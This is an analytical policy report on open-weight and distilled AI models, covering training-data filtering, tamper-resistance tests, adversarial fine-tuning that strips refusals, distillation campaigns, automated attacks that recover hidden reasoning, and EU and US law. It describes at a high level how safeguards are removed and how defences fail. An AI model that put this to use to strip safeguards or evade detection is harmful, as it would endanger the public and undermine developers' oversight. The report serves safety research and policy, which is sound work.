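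The researchers tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology, much as FAR.AI did to measure the safety gap. A model can score 46% on the public version of this test by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which a model has to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

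The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text and up to 10,000 training steps (adjustments of the weights). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid those defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Filtering should therefore survive ordinary fine-tuning by honest downstream actors.

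Ten thousand steps is still not many. The extra text was about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle would be finding good texts. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble, but this work would only have to be done once. The 10,000-step figure also comes from the team that built the models, although they have released the models so that other researchers can try to do better.

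A model can also use information that it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models research abstracts containing the answers, the models answered well. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a document can also read it, so the model may add little. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, could prevent this, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who combined several methods. They also tried teaching models false facts about dangerous biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores.

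O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against knowledge than against tendencies such as toxicity because facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in the safety of open-weight models. They say it is unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering, since these models may learn more from each dangerous passage that slips through. Filters also have to handle many languages, and images as well as text. Even a perfect filter might not be enough if a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

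The best evidence on model size is encouraging, since filtering the training data had a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters without medical text, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a history article with one paragraph on surgery would lose only that paragraph. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered model scored around chance on medical entrance and licensing exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

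These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend would have to hold at much larger sizes to be reassuring about a model like Kimi K3. A larger model may also have learned more about related subjects, such as chemistry and cell biology, from which it could reconstruct part of what is missing.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that partially filtering training data can achieve very little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI filtered the training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. They found that gpt-oss was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. A model trained on half of a large collection may still encounter most of its facts, since important facts tend to appear in many documents.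 O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their list caught, which may explain their different result.

Developers of biological models have gone further. Evo 2 learned from genomes and ESM3 from proteins, rather than ordinary text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3's open version left out many viral proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by training it on the missing genomes. Nobody can tell how much of the lost ability they restored, because nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

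Filtering also withholds knowledge from people with good reasons to want it, including the virologists who already turn to more permissive models. A newer technique might help them. The developer trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of the weights, then removes that part before release. One training run thus produces two models, and the developer can offer the complete one to vetted users.

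Researchers disagree about whether a model gets worse at refusing when it knows less about a subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that a model refuses more precisely when it retains more of the hazardous subject, because it can then tell dangerous questions from similar harmless ones. Its method therefore marks hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. Rathi and Radford found, to their surprise, that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones. Both results could be right, because it is easier to recognise a medical question than to tell which medical questions are dangerous. More precise refusals would drive away fewer customers, but marking leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights for anyone who downloads them.

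### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

A developer can leave out detailed virology and lose few customers, because most people who use a chatbot never ask about it. Computer security is different because the dangerous skill is also the useful one. A programmer checking whether a website's login page is safe looks for the same flaws as an attacker, and both need to understand the code. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the open questions about filtering.

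A developer could delete detailed accounts of past attacks from the training data, but a model that was good enough at programming might work out new attacks. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove much of the model's programming knowledge, which many customers pay for. Distillation raises the same difficulty, since OpenAI suspects that a model trained on another model's outputs can learn attack skills from harmless coding and defensive work.

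Protection against hacking therefore depends mostly on controls over access and use, which no longer apply once someone downloads the model. This makes Premise 1 hardest to weaken in computer security, where legitimate customers have already switched models because of refusals.

### Training models to resist tampering

A developer can train a model so that later attempts to remove its safeguards fail, instead of removing knowledge from it. One approach simulates such attempts during training and teaches the model to keep refusing despite them, and another is circuit breaking. In both cases, the developer hopes that removing the safeguards will take too much time or data to be worthwhile, or will leave the model useless for anything else.

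These defences have a poor record. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In tests by other researchers, the best defence has withstood several hundred training steps. Defences that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of the recent tests. The researchers tried nine ways of removing the safeguards from each of 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For each pairing of model and method, they searched through 40 settings, as a persistent attacker might. They rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 0 to 1, and counted an attempt only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached a harmfulness score of at least 0.74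 under the most effective method.

| Version of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Worst harmfulness after tampering | General knowledge before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No extra defence | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL, a form of circuit breaking | 0.87 | About 45% |
| TAR, which simulates tampering during training | 0.76 | About 18% |

TAR achieved a modest improvement but cut the model's score by more than half, partly because the model stopped answering in the format the test required. Few customers would accept such a large drop. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves. Two of these reduced Llama models' scores to between 7% and 9% and still did not prevent the removal of safeguards. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

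Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, in which training was short and only 2% of the examples were harmful. With carefully tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. The weaker attack resembles what might happen when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records without noticing a few bad examples. Tamper resistance may therefore become useful against accidents before it stops anyone who wants a copy without safeguards.

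OpenAI claims more success in making general good behaviour last than other researchers have had with refusals. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment, reported in June 2026, in which the company rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and concern for people's wellbeing. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, and later harmful training eroded the new traits less than it otherwise would have. This is OpenAI's own result, and defences have often looked strong until outsiders tested them. Good traits also can't replace keeping weapon-making knowledge out of a model if a determined attacker can eventually train those traits away.

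Hossain and colleagues tested defences meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests, not the filtering of training data, so their results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. But both kinds of defence face a problem that Casper and colleagues consider unsolved. Even thousands of steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that withstands that many steps may be no real barrier if suitable data are easy to get.

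### Testing a model as an attacker would

If a developer can't stop people from removing a model's refusals, it can at least test how dangerous the model will be without them before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They produced a version that almost never refused and gave it further training in biology and hacking. OpenAI didn't release this version.

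On one biology test, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts. The released version would therefore have been the wrong one to examine. The altered version still fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company examined whether an attacker could raise the model to the High danger level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The altered model beat o3, a closed model below the High level, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, but did worse than o3 on the other three and at hacking. The company's safety advisers concluded that it did not reach High in either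 field. Since other open-weight models already did about as well on most of the biology tests, OpenAI judged that the release would add little and went ahead.

The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates even that small addition, because Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the extra training. The conclusion about the High level is less secure, because OpenAI can only test the methods it knows, and someone may later get more capability out of the same weights. The comparison with other models also has the weakness that its baseline changes as new models are released.

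Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Cost may be one reason, since imitating an attacker with a million dollars requires similar resources. A smaller developer could have an outside laboratory run the tests, but would have to share the model early and might have to delay the launch. Testing does not make the model safer, so it protects people only if the developer is willing to hold back a model that fails.

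A developer with doubts can also release a model in stages, offering it through an API for a few months and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues discuss another option, split deployment, in which users run most of the model themselves while the developer keeps the rest on its own servers. This slows the model down because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. It is also unclear how easily an attacker could reconstruct the withheld part.

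### Catching distillers

A developer has the best chance of stopping distillation while someone is still collecting its model's answers. On 1 October 2026, The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* described a campaign that OpenAI found in July. The campaign began with a few requests on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests.

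That is about four requests per user, too few for a limit on individual accounts to catch, so OpenAI had to look for a pattern in the requests that connected the accounts. It traced the pattern to more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether everyone involved was working together. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI did not disclose how many of the attempts succeeded, so OpenAI may have stopped the campaign before it did much harm or after the people behind it had collected what they wanted.

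Such campaigns have become routine. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Detection therefore seems to work to some extent, but distillers also seem able to replace lost accounts cheaply.

Identity checks make closed accounts harder to replace. Creating 15,000 false customers would take serious effort if each had to show an official document or a verified company registration. OpenAI has tightened its sign-up controls, although the reports don't describe the new requirements. Distillers can also avoid a developer's checks by buying access or transcripts from a reseller, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude's work this way. OpenAI has therefore worked with outside providers to close suspicious accounts on their services, but Tom's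 Hardware reports that OpenAI still has to protect partner-hosted versions of its models equally well.

Developers can help one another by sharing indicators, technical traces that let one company recognise a campaign another has already found. OpenAI shares them with other model providers, the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. Without this cooperation, one company's defences may send distillers to another company's models, as happened when Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to models with weaker safeguards. The companies also tend to have the same weaknesses. In July, independent researchers found they could recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could no longer do so after the companies acknowledged their report.

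### Hiding the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is valuable to a distiller because it can contain steps that the final answer leaves out, so developers often hide the full reasoning and show users a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much hiding the reasoning affects the transfer of hacking skills.

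The researchers trained identical copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive security. One student saw what an ordinary user sees, including the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of software tools. The other saw the teacher's exact reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after this first round of training. The researchers then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. After that, the student with the exact reasoning did better only with the largest amount of computing the researchers tested, while the other student did better with less computing.

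OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking ability. The results support this only in part, since the advantage from having the exact reasoning disappeared in some conditions. They also don't measure how much skill the visible answers pass on without it. If a copy can learn most of the skill from the answers and summaries, hiding the reasoning will slow a distiller down but won't prevent the copy from gaining the skill. The advantage at the highest level of computing is more worrying, because someone planning a serious attack would probably pay for as much computing as they could use.

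OpenAI has made its hidden reasoning much harder to obtain. It had six AI models automatically attack its systems and adapt to the responses. The table gives the average success rates of these attacks.

| What the attack tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

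If these rates applied to 16,000 attempts like those of July, the number of successes would fall from 8,640 to 32 for earlier requests, and from 3,664 to 144 for current ones. Even a few hundred examples would be of little use to a company that wants millions. But OpenAI ran these tests itself and chose the attackers, and people working for months may find approaches that its automated attackers missed. The tests also did not measure distillation from visible answers, which remains possible however well the company hides the rest.

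### The cost to honest users

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to check. An engineer who gets a wrong answer may be able to find the mistaken step in the full reasoning, but a summary may skip it. Safety researchers lose more, because the reasoning can show why a model did something harmful and whether it recognised that it was being tested. If only the developer can read the full reasoning, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account. A developer could give selected researchers access under a confidentiality agreement, but they would still need the developer's permission to investigate its product.

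Detection can also catch people who are doing nothing wrong. The Frontier Model Forum notes that distillers' methods all have harmless uses, which makes distillation hard to identify. A university that has a model mark thousands of essays and explain each mark in detail could send requests very much like those of a distiller who wants to learn how the model judges quality. A company that creates practice questions for its own software could raise the same suspicion. Closing either account would give a legitimate customer a reason to leave, perhaps for an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

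A low rate of successful extraction is not enough to show that a defence is good, because a developer could reduce the rate to zero by blocking everyone who asks for an explanation. To judge the trade-off, outsiders would also need to know how often the defence interrupts ordinary work.

### Which premises the measures weaken

| Measure | Premises it can weaken | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | 1, in fields such as biology; 2, because removing refusals gains customers less there; 4, because it is cheap | The developer, a little; scientists who need the missing knowledge |
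| A fuller version for trusted users | 2, because customers with good reasons need not look elsewhere | The developer, which has to vet them; users who wait for approval |
| Tamper resistance | 1, but so far mainly against accidents | All users, if the model becomes less capable |
| Release tests and staged release | 1, if the developer holds back a dangerous model | The developer; people who wanted the weights sooner |
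| Detection and identity checks | 1, for distilled copies; 3, if weaker copies take fewer customers | The developer; honest customers who face checks or lose accounts |
| Hidden reasoning | 1 and 3, probably slightly | Users and outside researchers |
| Sharing indicators | 1 and 3, for every company that takes part | The participating companies |

Filtering can affect premise 4 because its safety tax is small. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the training compute, compared with about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. A developer under pressure would therefore save almost no compute by leaving out such a filter, but might still do so to keep customers in biology, whose business could matter more.

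Measures against distillation have the strongest commercial case, because they also protect the developer's revenue. A developer that publishes weights and loses nothing when they are misused has little financial reason to filter thoroughly, even though durable safeguards matter most for its models.

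## Rules, liability and enforcement for modified and distilled models

The law could give developers of open-weight models a reason to build durable safeguards where the market gives them none. It could also put duties on whoever removes safeguards, or on the companies that host and sell the resulting models. A rule has to change what somebody earns to slow a race to the bottom, so it matters who must comply, whether that includes the person who removes the safeguards, and whether removing them is still profitable. Most existing rules apply to the original developer, who is the easiest to find.

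### The EU's test for modifiers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A company based outside the EU counts if it supplies the model there. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025), which enforces these duties, addresses this in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

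A common estimate of the computing needed for training, counted in arithmetic operations, is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and someone later removes its refusals by training it on 10 million more. Suppose also that a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The third row of the table assumes further training on about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training used, the same proportion as when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology.

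| | Tokens | Operations | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $17 million |
| The one-third line | 6.7 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
| Restoring filtered knowledge | 11 billion | 6.7 × 10²¹ | $9,300 |
| Removing refusals | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $8 |

Removing the refusals uses about 1/670,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold, and even restoring the filtered knowledge uses 1/600. A change that involved no training would count as zero. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, which makes little difference here.

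The Commission chose this threshold because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. That is reasonable for new skills, which usually take a lot of training. It is a poor guide to safeguards, since FAR.AI removed them with little compute and drastically changed some models' behaviour. Removing refusals could therefore meet the Commission's underlying criterion, a significant change in systemic risk, while falling far short of the threshold.

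The European Commission could correct this by adding a second test based on what a modification does to the model's safeguards, which would probably not require a new law. Its *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are non-binding, that the authoritative interpretation of the Act is left to the EU's Court of Justice, and that the Commission will consider each case individually. The guidelines say that few modifications meet the current test and that the approach may change.

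It would still miss many of the people who strip safeguards from models. Under the Act, a model reaches the market only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A company that offers a stripped copy to attract customers would be covered, but a hobbyist who uploads one for fun might not be. The platform that stores the file isn't the provider either, because under the guidelines the provider is whoever developed and uploaded the model.

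The Act applies more readily to companies that distill models than to those that modify them. The student is a model in its own right, so a company that sells it in Europe is normally its provider, without having to meet the one-third test. The heavier duties are less certain to apply, because they begin when a model matches the capabilities of the most advanced ones, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Distillation may let a developer reach a given ability with less computing, so a capable student could stay below that figure. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it first has to find out what the model can do.

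### What the original developer owes

Every provider must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, unless the model is open-source and doesn't pose systemic risk. The provider of a model with systemic risk, open or closed, must also notify the Commission, test the model as an adversary would, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

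Under the guidelines, a developer can't escape these duties by citing its model's refusals, because existing or planned safeguards aren't a reason to classify a model as harmless. Safeguards do count towards the duty to reduce risk, and the important question for open-weight models is how much they count when anyone can remove them. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. That implies the original provider should foresee smaller changes, and the removal of refusals is among the most foreseeable. On this reading, a developer would have to show that its open-weight model is acceptably safe without refusals, which would be a strong reason to filter the training data.

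The Commission has yet to apply the Act to a case like this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

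Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In October the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks their models had carried out during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described a risk close to the one in premise 4, telling reporters that global competition puts some companies under pressure and that they might release products they haven't tested enough (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

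All this attention is on developers and recent models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, including Llama 3.3, whose safeguards journalists easily removed.

### A ban defined by the harm

One European rule does apply to people who remove safeguards from models, because it depends on what a system produces rather than how much computing was used. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

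The ban covers a system whose provider intends it for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images because its provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Someone who removes an image model's safeguards and sells it as a "nudification" app is therefore the provider of a banned system, however little the removal cost. Professional users also break the law if they bypass a lawful system's safeguards to make these images. The AI Act's rules for users don't apply to people acting privately, so stopping them depends on criminal law.

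The amending regulation limits what it requires of the original developer. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, precautions must withstand foreseeable workarounds that need no "significant technical modification". Recitals explain a law and are not binding by themselves, but this one suggests that a developer is not at fault merely because an expert can retrain its model. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decisions, had asked for such protection for open-source developers who take reasonable care. This protection also gives developers less reason to make their safeguards durable.

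On the first day of the ban, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps in their stores, search results and social networks. An anonymous app maker can ignore a regulator in Brussels but still needs customers to find the app. The approach works because nearly everyone can recognise these images and agrees that they are harmful. A similar rule for hacking would be harder to write, because Hugging Face may need the same tool as an attacker to investigate an intrusion.

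### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation, which regulators' fines don't provide. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. According to Inside Privacy, the revision extends the directive to AI and other software and widens the range of damage for which people can claim.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer, however much computing the modification used. Unless product-safety rules already define a substantial modification, a change counts as one only if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

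Removing refusals clearly increases the risk. The other condition, that the change was unforeseen, is harder to meet because a competent developer of an open-weight model foresees this removal, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A modifier could therefore argue that the developer is still the manufacturer. A court might well reject the argument, but the wording gives a careful developer an odd reason to leave the removal of refusals out of its risk assessment.

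The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the hobbyist is again not liable, but a business that builds the hobbyist's model into a product it sells is covered. If a company sells a health app based on a copy with its safeguards removed, and the app recommends a dose that injures a patient, the patient can claim against the company without proving carelessness. The patient must normally still show that the app was defective and caused the injury.

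The directive is poorly suited to fraud and hacking. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, and only individuals can claim. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam written by a model with its safeguards removed has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover, and a company can't claim when an attacker wrecks its network. The directive therefore does more about accidents in ordinary use than about deliberate misuse.

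The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, and each member state had to write it into national law by 9 December. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft laws by June. France and Spain had not begun by the end of 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. Where a country has not passed its law, an injured person generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone. Courts there have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and how far that is will vary between countries.

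### American state laws

State laws in the United States focus on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶ operations, but the law covers only developers that used that much computing themselves. The person who removed refusals in the earlier example would have to use about 17 million times as much computing to be covered.

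New York's RAISE Act once had a clause that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. The legislature passed that version in June 2025, but its main duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a start-up that distilled one cheaply would have had few obligations. Lawmakers then rewrote the act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law more closely. California's definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation, and a definition copied from it would cover a distilled model only if that model crossed the general computing threshold.

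These laws can weaken premise 4, because a large developer that has published a safety plan can't quietly abandon it. They don't affect the price or appeal of a copy stripped of its safeguards. They may even increase the copy's advantage slightly, since only the careful developer pays for compliance.

### Sanctions against distillers

The federal government has concentrated on foreign companies that distil American models. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, describing industrial-scale campaigns, mostly from China, that used proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract the models' abilities (summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael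 Kratsios, who wrote the memorandum, thinks distillers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models. Toner also does not think the copies match the originals.

The memorandum commits the government to share intelligence with American companies but only to explore ways of holding distillers accountable, according to The Next Web. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the policy needs specific penalties and should address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. A second memorandum, in June, told the defence secretary and the director of the National Security Agency to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying, Government Executive (2026) reported. In July, during the dispute over Kimi K3, the administration threatened sanctions.

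The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, would make such penalties more systematic. It would require the government to assess extraction campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, the day before NSTM-4 appeared (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes both). Published assessments would improve on the White House's unsupported accusation about K3.

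Sanctions could cut a company off from American customers, suppliers and banks, which could make distillation less profitable if the company depends on any of them. But sanctions can't undo downloads of a model's weights, and a developer that gives its weights away has no download revenue to lose. Restricting access to chips would probably be more effective, because a distiller needs them for its next model.

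Neither the memorandum nor the bill is mainly about safeguards. A company that distilled Claude would be equally liable to sanctions whether it rebuilt every refusal or none, while a company that trained an unsafe model entirely on its own data would not be liable. Sanctions address free riding by protecting the developer's investment, and they affect safety only to the extent that the developer spends the protected revenue on it.

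### Who can be made to pay

A claim for damages deters someone only if the victim can find them and they have money. A simple estimate of what a person should expect to pay is:

expected payment = chance of having to pay × the smaller of the harm and the person's assets

Suppose a stripped copy causes €1 million of harm. The other figures are invented too.

| Defendant | Assets | Chance of having to pay | Expected payment |
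|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous person who stripped the model | €20,000 | 5% | €1,000 |
| Foreign company that hosts the copy | €2 million | 10% | €100,000 |
| European company that sells an app built on it | €5 million | 80% | €800,000 |
| Original developer | Billions | 30% | €300,000 |

The person who removed the safeguards expects to pay for only a thousandth of the harm, so even a very strict law would hardly affect the decision to remove them. Raising damages tenfold would not change this, because the person cannot pay more than they own. The company selling the app expects to pay for most of the harm, which gives it good reason to choose another model. Liability for deployers therefore raises the legal cost of a stripped copy in the inequality for switching, which weakens premise 2 among established businesses.

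The original developer is an attractive target for lawsuits because it can pay damages. But as the earlier calculation of the return on safety suggested, making it liable for every copy stripped of safeguards may encourage durable safeguards while weakening its incentive to have the model refuse requests. A narrower rule could avoid the second effect by making the developer liable only when it had failed to take an available, affordable and durable precaution, such as filtering detailed virology out of the training data. Refusing fewer customers would then not reduce what it owed.

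### Licences, hosts and cloud providers

A developer can use the licence for its weights to forbid harmful uses or the removal of safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, considers such terms hard to enforce and mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. Licences do influence companies with lawyers. A bank, for example, will probably not use a copy that it knows breaches the licence, but it was already unlikely to use a copy without safeguards.

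The European Commission's guidelines let an open-source licence restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate. But they also require the licence to let people modify the model freely, so a developer who bans removing safeguards outright could lose the open-source exemption. This doesn't matter for models with systemic risk, because the exemption doesn't apply to them.

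Platforms that host models are easier to find than the people who upload them. A platform such as Hugging Face could take down copies that their makers advertise as unrestricted, or at least those with dangerous abilities in biology. This would mainly stop casual users. A company that runs a copy without safeguards and rents out access is a better target for enforcement, because it can see users' requests and has revenue to lose. Few people can run the largest models at home, so a duty on such companies would block the easiest way to use those models without safeguards.

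Cloud providers, which rent out processors, are further from the harm. They usually can't see what a customer is computing, and customers with confidential data want to keep it private. Checking customers' identities is more realistic than monitoring their computations. It would stop a company under sanctions from renting chips in its own name and give investigators a starting point, though companies could evade the check by using resellers or shell companies. None of these duties would cover small models, which run on a laptop.

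### Tiered release and compulsory tests

Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer's freedom to publish weights should depend on how safe it can show the model to be. The simplest version might have three tiers. Developers could publish weak models freely, publish stronger ones after they pass tests with the safeguards removed, and offer the most dangerous ones only through an API or to vetted users. This addresses premise 1 directly, since nobody can easily strip the safeguards from weights that the developer never released.

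*Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations' longer version of the report, uses an example from 2025 to show a problem with voluntary tiers. Anthropic had warned that Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which by July scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, was free for anyone to download. General benchmarks reveal little about whether a model can help people make weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Without common tests, nobody could tell whether DeepSeek had taken a greater risk or Anthropic had been too cautious.

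Mandatory testing, which Amodei proposed in his reply to the open-weights letter, would provide the comparison. The AI Act already requires similar testing for models with systemic risk, but providers run most of the tests themselves. In the United States, senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). At the maximum rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million, which is serious for a start-up but small for a company with revenue in the tens of billions.

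A test would have to satisfy three conditions to affect the race. First, testers would have to examine each model in the form that downstream actors could give it. They would test an open-weight model with its refusals removed, but could leave a closed model's filters in place if its developer controls them. Second, the threshold would have to depend on capability rather than training compute, because distillation weakens the link between the two. Third, failing would have to carry consequences, such as a delay in publishing the weights. A developer that could publish regardless would gain little from passing and might prefer to fail early and at little expense.

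### The objections

Testing costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If a thorough test costs $1 million, a start-up earning $5 million a year spends a fifth of its revenue on it, while a company earning $50 billion spends 0.002%. Governments can pay for small developers' tests or exempt weak models. The EU's one-third compute threshold is also meant to spare small firms, and the Commission says most fine-tuning will never trigger a provider's duties. That leniency is right for a company teaching a model to draft contracts, but it also covers someone removing the model's refusals. A rule about safeguards would separate the two more fairly than a lower compute threshold, which would apply to both.

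A ban on removing safeguards would hurt researchers by making studies like FAR.AI's illegal. A better law would ban offering the altered models to the public. This would mostly not affect researchers, although they would still need a lawful way to share altered models with one another.

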